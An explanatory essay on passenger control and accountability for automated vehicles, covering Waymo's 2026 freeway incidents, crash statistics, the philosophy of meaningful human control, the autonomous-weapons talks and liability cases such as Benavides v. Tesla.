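In May 2026, Elliot Slade and his partner were riding in a Waymo on Highway 101 near San Francisco when it drove through a line of cones into a construction zone and sped up. ABC7's *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026) recounts that a highway patrol car followed, with officers shouting "Stop Waymo". The car eventually left the freeway and entered a residential neighbourhood. The passengers and officers apparently understood what was wrong, but "Pull over" might not have helped much, because the same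 software would have had to pick a safe spot inside the zone it had failed to recognise.

Waymo paused its freeway rides that month and recalled the software of nearly 3,900 cars in June. It resumed them in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. In November, three more Waymos entered a closed construction zone on the same highway, and another tried to pass patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then banned the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, starting 11 November.

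California's ban on Waymo robotaxis on freeways will last until the company proves that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo also suspended freeway rides in its other markets. These measures change the software or restrict where the cars drive, but none gives a passenger a faster way to stop the car.

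Passengers can sometimes save themselves by getting out. Later in November, a Waymo stopped on railway tracks at a station in San Diego as the gates came down. The two passengers left at once, according to a security guard's account in Mondo's *Robotaksi završio na šinama, pa ubacio u rikverc i probio rampu*. The empty car then reversed through the gate, breaking the gate and the car's rear window. Nobody was hurt, and the city's transit operator is investigating why the car stopped there.

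That escape depended on the doors opening. A passenger in San Francisco filmed herself pulling the inside handle of a Waymo that had reached her destination, but the door did not open. A support agent asked over the loudspeaker whether she had pulled it twice, then unlocked the car remotely. Estado de Minas' *Passageira fica presa em táxi que dirige sozinho* (2026) reports that she had received no official explanation. The delay was an inconvenience at the kerb, but even a short call to Support might have taken too long on the tracks in San Diego.

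When people outside the car are hostile, passengers may want to stay in and drive off. Passengers who had been threatened or harassed told reporters that they felt powerless, according to Jalopnik's *Passengers Threatened And Harassed In Driverless Taxis Feel 'Powerless' To Protect Themselves*. Waymo responded by listing what riders can already do, such as calling 911 through the app, talking to Support, changing the destination or pulling over. None of these moves a blocked car. A human driver might reverse or edge forward until people stepped aside, but pedestrians can easily trap a car that reliably stops for them. Waymo has told riders that the car may stay put until the police arrive and may speak to bystanders through an external loudspeaker.

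### Do driverless taxis crash less often?

A passenger with so few controls depends almost entirely on how well the car drives. Most of the evidence on this concerns Waymo, and much of it comes from the company itself.

Waymo's latest analysis covers more than 270 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. It follows Waymo's June update (2026) and an earlier peer-reviewed study, which eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* summarises. IIHS published an independent study in July, which ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than human drivers* describes.

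| Analysis | Driverless miles | Crashes with any injury | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, peer-reviewed | 56 million | | 85% fewer suspected serious injuries, 92% fewer pedestrian crashes, 96% fewer crashes at intersections |
| Waymo, to March 2026 | 220 million | 82% fewer | 94% fewer serious or fatal, 82% fewer with an airbag deployed |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 270 million | 82% fewer | 95% fewer serious or fatal |
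| IIHS, crashes from 2021 to 2024 | 50 million | 81% fewer | 68% fewer police-reportable, 85% fewer involving a single vehicle |

Waymo counts all crashes, whoever was at fault, and compares them with an estimate for human drivers in the same areas. It says its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than that estimate. If this is 82% fewer, human drivers would have had about 1,026 such crashes over the same distance, and Waymo's cars had about 185. Chance variation in a count of 185 would put the reduction between 79% and 85%, so chance can't explain the reduction. An error in the estimate for human drivers could change the result more than chance could.

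Deaths are too rare for a similar comparison. American drivers average a little over one death per 100 million miles, so they would average about three over the total distance Waymo has driven.

Companies have had to report even minor scrapes to NHTSA, while human drivers don't report roughly half of their crashes to the police, so IIHS had to filter the data before comparing the two. Its researchers judged that only 22% of 736 reported incidents, which involved several companies, would have reached the police if a person had been driving. Of these, 64 involved Waymos without a human driver. Waymo's rate was therefore 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

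Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, is sceptical because crash data for automated cars are much harder to sort than data for human drivers. The defence of sorting is that, without it, incidents as minor as a robotaxi scraping its underside would be compared with human crashes reported to the police. The sorting would also have to be very inaccurate to reverse the result. Even if IIHS had missed as many Waymo crashes as it counted, Waymo's rate would be 2.56 per million miles, still 37% below the human rate.

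The results for individual cities are less certain. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, though IIHS warned that the Austin sample was small. *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reports that the insurers' association NAMIC still wants claims data on the causes and costs of crashes before its members price automated miles differently.

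The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, drowsy or on the phone, so a Waymo that beats it may not drive better than a sober, attentive person. The average is still the fair comparison for everyone else on the road, because those are the drivers they meet. A passenger choosing between a Waymo and a cab with a good professional driver would need a comparison with drivers like that, which neither Waymo nor IIHS supplies.

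This evidence doesn't establish whether the cars are safe on freeways. In March 2026 Waymo was still using a human baseline for surface streets. The construction-zone incidents that led to California's ban could easily have killed a worker, but they caused no collisions and so don't appear in crash counts. Waymo's results also don't apply to other companies. Tesla's robotaxis had more accidents than human drivers during their introduction in Austin, according to Engadget.

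### A passenger's button in an aircraft

In some light aircraft, anyone aboard can press a guarded button to start Garmin's Autoland if the pilot collapses, a control that no robotaxi offers. The system picks an airport, taking into account weather, fuel and runway length. It sends air traffic control updates on its actions, flies to the airport, lands, brakes and shuts down the engine, while screens show the passengers what is happening.

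Unlike the robotaxi's button, which is for stopping the car, this one lets a passenger hand the flying over to software. An aircraft can't pull over and wait for help, so the system has to finish the flight by itself. The passenger needs no flying skill and only has to judge whether the pilot can still fly, which someone in the next seat can do better than a sensor can. A mistaken press does little harm, because a healthy pilot can switch the system off.

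In Autoland's first real use, in the King Air over Colorado, the system started by itself and only the two pilots were on board. The flight therefore didn't show whether a frightened passenger would find the button in time.

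## What is meaningful human control, and can a person aboard provide it?

A Level 2 driver can steer but a robotaxi passenger can't, so only the driver's car is under human control in the ordinary sense. The theory of meaningful human control can lead to the opposite conclusion, because it also takes into account people outside the vehicle and whether anyone understands the machine well enough to be accountable for it.

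### A phrase from the weapons debate

Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns against harm from weapons, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate on autonomous weapons in 2013. The British government had promised that its weapons would always be under human control. Article 36 replied that the promise meant little until the government explained what such control involved. A soldier who presses a button each time a light comes on is a human in the loop, but knows nothing about the target. The organisation therefore called for meaningful human control over each attack.

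In 2015 the American defence analysts Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre tried to define the phrase more precisely in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*. They wanted operators to make informed, conscious decisions about using a weapon, and to know enough about the target, the weapon and the surroundings to judge whether an attack is lawful. They also wanted designers to test the weapon and armed forces to train its operators, to make this control work in practice. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 could have held its fire, but it would not have met this standard because it lacked information about the air traffic and training in spotting false alarms.

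Definitions of this kind focus on one operator, such as a military commander. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues, 2022) compares them with the road traffic conventions of 1949 and 1968, which tie control to one person's ability to steer the vehicle directly. By that standard, nobody controls a robotaxi, even one that drives well, because no one can steer it directly.

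### Tracking and tracing

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, two philosophers at Delft University of Technology, proposed a different account in 2018, building on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. In one of Fischer and Ravizza's examples, a learner turns right in a car with dual controls. If she had tried to go anywhere else, the instructor would have made the car turn right anyway. She could not have made the car go another way, but she turned it for her own reasons, so she is responsible for the turn. For Fischer and Ravizza, responsibility depends on whether the action came from a process that responds to reasons and is the person's own.

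Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended this idea from the mind to machines and the organisations around them. On their account, a system is under meaningful human control if it meets two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system's behaviour responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people.
- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and recognises their own moral responsibility for what it does.

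Suppose a car comes up behind a cyclist on a narrow street, and the driver wants to pass without frightening or hurting her. The car waits until the other lane is clear, then overtakes with plenty of room. Whether this counts as tracking depends on what the car would have done in other circumstances. If it would have waited longer behind a wobbling child and passed sooner on a wide, empty road, its behaviour varies with the driver's reasons. It was not tracking those reasons if it slowed down only because its map wrongly showed roadworks there, even though the cyclist came to no harm.

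Now suppose the car hits the cyclist because its cameras work badly in low sun. The tracing condition requires someone who knew about this weakness and accepted responsibility for its effects. That could be an engineer who could restrict the function, or a driver who learned about the weakness in training. If the engineer thought the driver was responsible for dealing with glare, and the driver had never heard of the weakness, nobody meets the condition.

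Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven saw this split as a particular danger in cars with both manual and automatic modes. The manufacturer knows the car's limits but passes responsibility to the driver through the terms and conditions. The driver accepts that responsibility but overestimates the car, or their own ability to take over.

In this theory, Santoni de Sio and colleagues count drivers, policymakers and traffic rules as part of the "system", along with the vehicle's hardware and software. If the software misses the cyclist but the driver brakes in time, the car and driver together have still responded to the reason for stopping. A supervisor can therefore make up for the software's failure to respond, but only if there is enough time to notice the error and act.

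### Near and distant reasons

Many people have reasons that bear on how a car should behave. Santoni de Sio and colleagues arrange these reasons on a scale by how closely they relate to the vehicle's next movement. The scale might look like this for the street with the cyclist.

| Reason | Whose it is | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid that cyclist | The driver's and the cyclist's | Steering and braking in the next second |
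| Overtake before the bend | The driver's | The manoeuvre over the next few seconds |
| Reach the station by six | The driver's or a passenger's | The route and the pace of the trip |
| Obey the 30 km/h limit | The lawmakers' | The speed of every car on the street |
| Make the district safe for cycling | The city planners' | Street layouts and speed limits for years |

The nearest three correspond to operational, tactical and strategic effort in driving. The other two belong to people who may never sit in the car. A planner who lowers the speed limit changes how thousands of cars behave, provided they keep to it. More automation can therefore mean more human control of this kind, because software that always keeps to the limit responds to the planner better than a driver who ignores it.

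The scale doesn't settle conflicts, however. A driver who is late for a train may want to do 50 km/h on a street where the planner wants 30, and the car can't track both. Suryana's doctoral thesis at Delft, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles* (2026), draws on interviews with experts about such cases. The experts usually gave several reasons for a single manoeuvre. The meaning of a reason could also change with the time scale, so that efficiency meant a good route for the whole trip but smooth changes of speed for a single manoeuvre. For a car overtaking a cyclist, the experts put the cyclist's safety first and allowed some flexibility about traffic rules.

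Suryana also developed a way for software to score possible paths by how well they serve each person's reasons. A simplified example with invented numbers shows how much the overall scores depend on the weight given to each reason. Suppose a solid line that cars may not cross divides the street. Each path gets a score from 0 to 1 for the cyclist's safety, the driver's time and respect for the line.

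| Option | Cyclist's safety | Driver's time | Respect for the line | Total, weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | Total, weights 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind the cyclist | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Squeeze past inside the lane | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Cross the line and pass wide | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

With the first set of weights, the car stays behind the cyclist. If its designers move a tenth of the total weight from the line to the driver's time, the car crosses the line. The car is working as designed in both cases, but the tracing condition requires someone to understand how the chosen weights affect its driving and to accept responsibility for them. Suryana's full method also penalises solutions that give one person's reasons no weight. This keeps the software from ignoring the cyclist completely, but it can't determine how much weight she deserves.

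### Four properties for designers

Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2023) turned tracking and tracing into four properties that a design team can look for:

- People have specified where the system may operate on moral as well as technical grounds, and it stays within those bounds. A robotaxi might be able to drive past the scene of a shooting, for example, but its operator may decide that it should keep away.
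- The people and the machine have compatible representations of the situation and of each other. A driver who believes the car has detected a lorry when it hasn't lacks this.
- People have the ability and authority to control the system that their responsibility calls for.
- The machine's actions can be linked to decisions by people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

Matching a driver's responsibility to their ability is particularly hard in Level 2 cars. The driver has full authority over the brake and the steering wheel, but no driver can reliably correct a swerve that leaves half a second to react. More authority wouldn't help, so the designers would have to prevent the swerve, make it slower or take responsibility for it themselves.

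### A supervisor, a passenger and a mission commander

The Ford driver who hit a stationary Honda in San Antonio had a working brake and steering wheel. Neither the driver nor BlueCruise responded to the car ahead, so together they failed to track one of the most immediate reasons to brake. It is also doubtful that the tracing condition was met. The driver was officially responsible but, according to the NTSB, relied too heavily on the automation. Ford's engineers presumably understood its limits better, but supervising it was the driver's job. A person at the wheel may therefore lack meaningful human control even when nothing prevents them from steering.

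Another supervisor might provide meaningful human control in the same car. A driver has both the understanding and the ability to act if they know that the software can miss stationary vehicles, watch the road, and take over when the car ahead swerves. But this works only if the driver stays attentive and errors develop slowly enough for them to respond.

A robotaxi passenger does little more than choose a destination. On an ordinary ride, the car responds to that choice, to the traffic rules and to everyone's wish to avoid a crash, so the ride meets the tracking condition. It also meets the tracing condition if the company's engineers and safety managers know the software's limits and accept responsibility for them. The ride is then under meaningful human control, even though nobody aboard can steer.

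The Waymo that drove into a construction zone on Highway 101 tracked human reasons poorly. It sped up even though its passengers, the officers shouting at it and the people who had put out the cones all had reasons for it to stop. Tracing may still have held if someone at Waymo understood this weakness and could have kept the cars off freeways, but outsiders can't tell who knew what. The company could suspend freeway rides afterwards, a power no passenger had.

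A fighter pilot who acts as mission commander is a mixed case. Suppose the pilot orders the software to intercept a particular aircraft, stay above 5,000 feet and not cross a border, and leaves the manoeuvres to it. If the software keeps to these limits and breaks off when the pilot changes the order, it tracks the reasons the pilot has stated. But if it obeys the order and turns so hard that the pilot passes out, it fails to track a reason that the pilot never thought to mention.

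Tracing is harder for this pilot to meet, because it requires knowing how the software tends to behave. The X-62A's software changed so often during the tests that what a pilot learned about it one day might not have applied the next. The engineers who maintain the aircraft's safety trips can meet it more easily, because the trips stayed the same. Meaningful human control of the flying therefore has to come from the engineers as well as the pilot. Control of the decision to attack depends more on the pilot, who needs reliable information about the target and enough time to use it.

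### What Tesla drivers described

Researchers at Delft have also applied the two conditions to real drivers. *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems* (Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2025) analyses 99 of 103 interviews with users of Tesla's Autopilot and FSD Beta, an earlier version of its Full Self-Driving software. The four interviews left out were held in German. The interviews lasted 78 minutes on average.

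To assess tracking, the researchers looked at what drivers said about four safety features. They asked whether each feature had worked as Tesla describes and whether the driver had felt safe.

| Feature | What drivers valued | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic emergency braking | It stopped for a vehicle the driver hadn't noticed | It braked for nothing, or ignored debris on the road |
| Collision warning | It alerted a driver to a car veering in from the next lane | It warned about distant cars and sounded false alarms after reboots |
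| Lane keeping | It made long motorway trips less tiring | It passed too close to parked cars, and once drove straight on from a turning lane |
| Blind-spot monitoring | It showed vehicles the driver couldn't see | Sunlight blinded a camera |

Lane keeping and blind-spot monitoring did best. In more than 80% of the relevant passages, the feature worked as intended and the driver felt safe. Emergency braking and collision warnings were less consistent. Sometimes a feature worked as Tesla described but still alarmed the driver, as when a car stayed in its lane but came too close to parked vehicles. No driver felt good about a feature that had failed to work as described.

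When assessing tracing, the researchers treated the driver as the responsible person, because Tesla's instructions assign responsibility to the driver. Drivers generally accepted this, and one expected to lose in court if he blamed Autopilot. But accepting responsibility didn't always keep them attentive. Many were more relaxed when using Autopilot on motorways than when using FSD Beta, which they trusted less. When asked about keeping hands on the wheel, one driver answered "Autopilot no, FSD beta yes". Several said they had put weight on the wheel so that the car would register hands on it when there were none.

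Suryana and colleagues concluded that the two systems "do not fully satisfy" the requirements of meaningful human control. Their strongest evidence is the gap between what drivers accepted and what they did, because people had little reason to invent lapses that made them look bad. The study is weaker evidence of how common such lapses are, because the researchers found participants through online Tesla groups and by referral, and Tesla had chosen FSD Beta users partly by their safety scores. The software has also changed a lot since then.

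The study's definitions limit it more than its sample does. The researchers judged drivers' knowledge by whether they kept their hands on the wheel and stayed alert, which shows that they followed instructions but not that they understood the software. A driver could pass while wrongly believing that Autopilot detects every stationary lorry. The researchers also chose the driver as the responsible person in advance, so they couldn't find out whether someone at Tesla met the tracing condition instead.

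### Expert opinion and attempts at measurement

*A lack of meaningful human control for automated vehicles* (Calvert and Zgonnikov, 2025) reports the views of 11 invited experts from universities, research institutes, industry and government at a workshop, rather than the results of vehicle tests. The experts broadly agreed that drivers' control over Level 2 and Level 3 cars is often not meaningful, because drivers misunderstand the systems, trust them too much and sometimes don't know which mode the car is in. They also thought cars have too little backup for a driver who fails to respond.

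These views fit the crash investigations and experiments on supervision but add no independent measurements. The paper also treats Level 3 as if the driver had to stay vigilant throughout, but SAE's definition doesn't require this. The criticism therefore applies more clearly to Level 2, or to a Level 3 car that relies on the driver to take over quickly, than to a Level 3 car that can stop safely by itself.

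The experts proposed regular assessments of drivers in place of a single test early in life, and a certification process that examines software updates as well as new cars. Both would support tracing, because a driver's understanding of a car can go out of date as soon as the manufacturer changes the software.

Suryana's thesis examines how far researchers can measure meaningful human control. It draws in part on the Delft simulator study, in which drivers felt less understood when they and the software pushed the wheel in opposite directions. Data from the car can record these conflicts and so provide some evidence about tracking. Averages over a whole drive tend to hide them, because a kilometre of smooth driving can offset one dangerous disagreement.

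According to Suryana, tracing can't be inferred from behaviour alone. A driver who brakes promptly may understand the system well or may have been startled. A regulator with only the car's log couldn't tell which, and would also have to ask what the driver knew and who the driver thought was responsible.

Suryana also submitted short propositions for debate, as doctoral candidates at Delft do. One is that nobody will ever hear the statement "This system is fully under meaningful human control". Another is that the only way to keep operators feeling responsible is to make sure they continuously perceive the situation as potentially hazardous. If that is right, a Level 2 car can't be both relaxing and well supervised. The interviews offer some support, since drivers watched FSD Beta more closely because they trusted it less. But this evidence is much too weak to show that it is the only way.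 Drivers often accepted responsibility while they were relaxed, although they were no longer ready to act on it.

### Objections to the theory

The most common complaint about meaningful human control is that it is vague. Almost everyone can support it because each person can decide what "meaningful" means. Its defenders reply that tracking, tracing and the four properties have made it much more specific. Santoni de Sio and colleagues also use a table to evaluate tracing, which can show where in the chain nobody has the necessary understanding.

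This reply only partly succeeds. A regulator can use the theory to identify a clear failure, such as a driver who must answer for software they don't understand, but not to determine how much tracking is enough or whose reasons are relevant when people disagree. To approve or reject a car, the regulator needs a threshold, such as a maximum crash rate or a minimum time for takeover, and would have to get it from somewhere else.

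Another objection is that responding to someone's reasons isn't the same as being under their control. A bus may stop where a passenger wants to get off, but the passenger doesn't control the bus. Part of the reply is that a coincidence doesn't count as tracking, because the bus would also have to stop somewhere else if the relevant people had reasons for it to. Santoni de Sio and colleagues also acknowledge that they offer "a control philosophy, not an operational control theory". They want to preserve human responsibility even where nobody operates the machine.

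In a silent failure, the machine has by definition stopped responding to some important reason, and its designers' good intentions can't stop the car at that moment. Either someone must be able to brake in time, or its designers must have built in automatic safety limits. Meaningful human control in the philosophers' sense is therefore no substitute for the ability to intervene.

Critics also worry that if control is spread among drivers, programmers, managers and regulators, each can blame the others. Tracing is meant to prevent this by requiring at least one person who understands the system and accepts responsibility for it. But a company could technically meet that condition by naming a safety manager who understands the risks but has no power to stop a launch. The property that requires ability and authority to match responsibility rules this out. Calvert and Zgonnikov's experts made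 a related point when they distinguished nominal liability from real responsibility.

Some philosophers think the problem behind the theory is exaggerated. They deny that machines create new "responsibility gaps", cases in which harm occurs and nobody is clearly responsible. If engineers build a bridge to a sensible standard and a freak storm destroys it, there may be nobody to blame, and this needn't be a moral failure. The same could be true of harm caused by driverless cars.

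Santoni de Sio and colleagues answer that blame is only one kind of responsibility. People may also have a duty to explain what a system did, to account for it in public or to prevent harm. After a robotaxi crash that no one could have foreseen, blaming an engineer might be unfair, but the company would still owe the victim's family an explanation and have to prevent a similar crash. These duties are a good reason to keep the tracing condition even for a very safe car.

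### The weapons talks of 2026

Diplomats have the same difficulty with vague language, though they sometimes find the vagueness useful. Countries discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers and incendiary weapons. In 2023 its members asked a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems to agree on elements of an "instrument", without deciding whether this would be a binding treaty.

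The campaign Stop Killer Robots (2025) urged delegates to keep "meaningful human control in the use of force". The Group of Governmental Experts used other wording in its drafts, and the one dated 18 December called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" (CCW GGE LAWS, 2025). Delegates had already argued over what this phrase meant, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025).

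The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings spread over three years. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) puts the number of countries at 128. The report's wording became "control and human judgement". Three days before the adoption, Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) had recommended linking "human" to both words. In the adopted wording, "human" grammatically modifies only "judgement", so a government could argue that the control need not be human.

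The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, summarised the report the following week at a preparatory meeting for the November conference. His summary is in the meeting's transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He said the report requires control and human judgement to ensure that attacks comply with the law of armed conflict, and specifies how people exercise them. It also covers responsibility and measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life.

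The draft that Human Rights Watch discussed was more detailed. It called for oversight by a responsible chain of command and for limits on targets, area, duration and the number of attacks. It also required that only a human could change the targets or the mission, and that people could deactivate the weapon. Some of these details may later have been removed. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute and that important paragraphs were missing.

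The chair also said that whether the report covers a weapon depends on what the system can do, not its intended purpose, according to a United Nations transcript of the group's last session before adoption. A system fits the report's description of autonomous weapons if the people planning an attack give the software a category of targets and it decides which members to attack, whereas planners who pick out a particular formation of aircraft have chosen a specific group of targets themselves. US Directive 3000.09 makes a similar distinction.

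Countries agreed on the report but disagreed about what should follow. Austria wanted to begin negotiating a binding protocol at once. It argued that another round of discussion would settle nothing and warned that countries would otherwise develop conflicting interpretations of the law. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions. It argued that existing law applies in full, that autonomous weapons could reduce harm, and that each state should choose its own methods of human control. Turkey accepted the report on the understanding that it created no new legal standards, and opposed using the group's work as a step towards a binding treaty.

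Britain and China took less definite positions. Britain wanted a new mandate that could win broad support within the CCW. China supported further development of the rules and a mandate acceptable to everyone.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) made the most detailed argument for a treaty in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). It called the group's draft report a sufficient basis for negotiations, but wanted a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. It doubted that such weapons could reliably spare civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also wanted to limit autonomous attacks on objects to those that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A civilian bus can become a lawful target while it carries soldiers, but it may be carrying civilians again by the time the weapon strikes.

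Neither side got all it wanted from the review conference in November. According to A News, countries agreed to spend two years developing an instrument, but not to negotiate a binding treaty. The experts may recommend a legal form for the instrument, including a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the possibility of a binding treaty was "still open". The ICRC regretted the missed opportunity and pointed out that in a UN General Assembly committee the month before, 163 states had supported negotiations.

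These texts concern the use of force and don't govern how software flies an aircraft. Turkey stated for the record that it understands the report to allow autonomous navigation and self-protection within limits a human has already authorised, and not to require constant direct human control over a weapon at every phase of its use. That is one government's reading, but it fits the report's focus on attacks.

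A fighter could therefore meet the requirement for control and human judgement while its software makes every turn and the pilot never touches the stick. The weapons report offers no protection if one of those turns knocks the pilot out or sends the aircraft into a hill, so that protection has to come from flight-safety rules and from limits engineers build into the aircraft.

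## Who is answerable when the vehicle causes harm?

After a fatal crash, somebody is usually held answerable, even if nobody met the tracing condition beforehand. A criminal court decides whether anyone deserves punishment, and a civil court decides who pays the victims. The press and the public often assign blame long before either court hears the evidence.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that the people who operate automated systems can absorb blame and so protect the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone forms when people blame the nearest human, even though that person had only limited control over what the system did.

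One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators shut off pumps feeding the cooling system because they thought too much water was flowing. The control room had no gauge that directly measured the water level. Within two weeks, a newspaper blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes, but she objects to judging those mistakes in isolation, when managers had put off repairs and designers had left out information the operators needed.

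Aviation rules follow a similar pattern. US regulations have for decades made the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, and they still do, although software now does most of the flying. For certification purposes, an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so if the pilot then fails, only the pilot can officially have failed.

Blame doesn't always fall on the operator. In the mid-1980s, a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the technicians had no way to see the malfunction, and that by the time the story became public, months of inquiry had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. An operator is more likely to become a moral crumple zone after a highly publicised accident in which they could have stepped in, at least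 in principle.

### The Tempe prosecution

Within days of Uber's crash in Tempe, the city's police chief said that Uber would probably not be at fault, and he didn't rule out charges against the test driver. Investigators had not yet reported that Uber's software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, or that Uber disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever that software was driving.

Uber settled with members of Elaine Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash that killed her. In March 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for holding the company criminally liable, and prosecutors charged none of its managers or engineers. A grand jury indicted the driver for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

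The case fits Elish's idea only in part. The driver could probably have prevented the crash or made it less severe if she had been paying attention, so she had considerable control and deserved some of the blame. But she alone faced charges, even though Uber's managers and engineers had months to consider the crew size and the braking delay. This is partly because a prosecutor has to prove a particular defendant's guilt, and a video of someone looking down is much easier to present to a jury than a series of management decisions, none of which caused the death by itself.

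### Benavides v. Tesla

A civil jury can divide fault by percentage. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot engaged when he dropped his phone and bent down to get it. According to Electrek, the car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The impact pushed the Tahoe into two people, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

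The car had detected the stop sign, the parked Tahoe and one of the pedestrians, according to Quimbee's summary of the case, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*. But McGee also had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the software's speed control, as in the Katy crash. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have blocked Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for, and that its marketing had misled drivers about what the system could do.

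In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla.

| Part of the award | Amount |
|---|---|
| Compensation for the victims' losses | $129 million |
| McGee's 67% of the compensation | About $86.4 million |
| Tesla's 33% of the compensation | About $42.6 million |
| Punitive damages against Tesla alone | $200 million |
| Total against Tesla | About $242.6 million |

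McGee had settled with the plaintiffs before the trial, so his percentage of fault reduced what Tesla had to pay, but the verdict did not require him to pay anything. Punitive damages, which are meant to punish rather than compensate, make up more than four fifths of Tesla's total.

Judge Beth Bloom upheld the judgment on 20 February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. Tesla blames the crash on McGee's recklessness and denies that a defect caused it (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026). The plaintiffs reply that the jury had enough evidence to find that Autopilot's reputation had misled McGee and that defects contributed to the crash (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, 2026). The appeal was still pending in November.

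The punitive damages may be overturned on appeal even if the finding of fault is upheld. The Washington Legal Foundation, which supports Tesla's appeal, argues in a press release, *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), that the award has no legal basis because the jury held the driver primarily responsible. The driver's larger share of responsibility doesn't by itself rule out punitive damages, since a company can contribute a third of the cause and still have behaved badly enough to deserve punishment. The foundation's more serious argument is that Tesla did not behave that badly.

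The attorneys general of the circuit's three states want the court to throw out the judgment, or at least to cut the $200 million in punitive damages to three times the compensation, as 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026) reports. They say the trial court failed to apply a limit in Florida law. If the court triples only Tesla's share of the compensation, the limit is about $128 million and the award falls by $72 million. If it triples the whole compensation, the limit is $387 million, and the punitive damages are well within it.

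The verdict shows that one jury and one trial judge, applying Florida law, were willing to hold a manufacturer liable for a Level 2 crash even though the driver was plainly at fault. It doesn't establish that Autopilot is defective in general. Two California juries had found for Tesla in other Autopilot cases in 2023, and the Key Largo car ran software from 2019. The 33% figure was the jury's judgment, and another jury with the same evidence could have chosen 10% or 60%. A ruling from the Eleventh Circuit would carry more weight than the verdict, but Florida's courts could still interpret the state's law differently.

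### Britain's "user-in-charge"

A Level 2 driver is usually responsible for the driving, as any other driver would be, though under Benavides the manufacturer may have to share the cost. Britain and Germany have written separate rules for cars whose occupants are allowed to stop watching the road.

Under Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, when an authorised self-driving car's self-driving feature is engaged, a "user-in-charge" is someone who is in a position to take control of the car but isn't controlling it. This person commits no offence through the way the car drives. If the car runs a red light, the "authorised self-driving entity", typically the manufacturer, is responsible, according to the law firm Shoosmiths.

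In most other respects, the user-in-charge still counts as the driver. The immunity doesn't cover a driver's condition or qualifications, so it doesn't protect someone who is drunk or unlicensed. It also doesn't cover unpaid tolls, or a car that stops where it isn't allowed to if the user then walks away from it. A user who tampers with the car to make the feature work outside its authorised conditions also loses the immunity.

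When the car issues a takeover request, which the Act calls a "transition demand", the user's immunity lasts only until the transition period ends. After that, they answer as a driver even if they have not touched the wheel, unless the car's behaviour breaches certain requirements of its authorisation.

Someone who takes control in time keeps some protection too. If the car hands over while it is far too close to a lorry, for example, the new driver isn't guilty of an offence that results from what the car did, provided they have since driven as well as a careful and competent driver could be expected to in that situation.

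All of this concerns criminal offences. Under a 2018 act, victims can claim compensation from the vehicle's insurer, which can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible.

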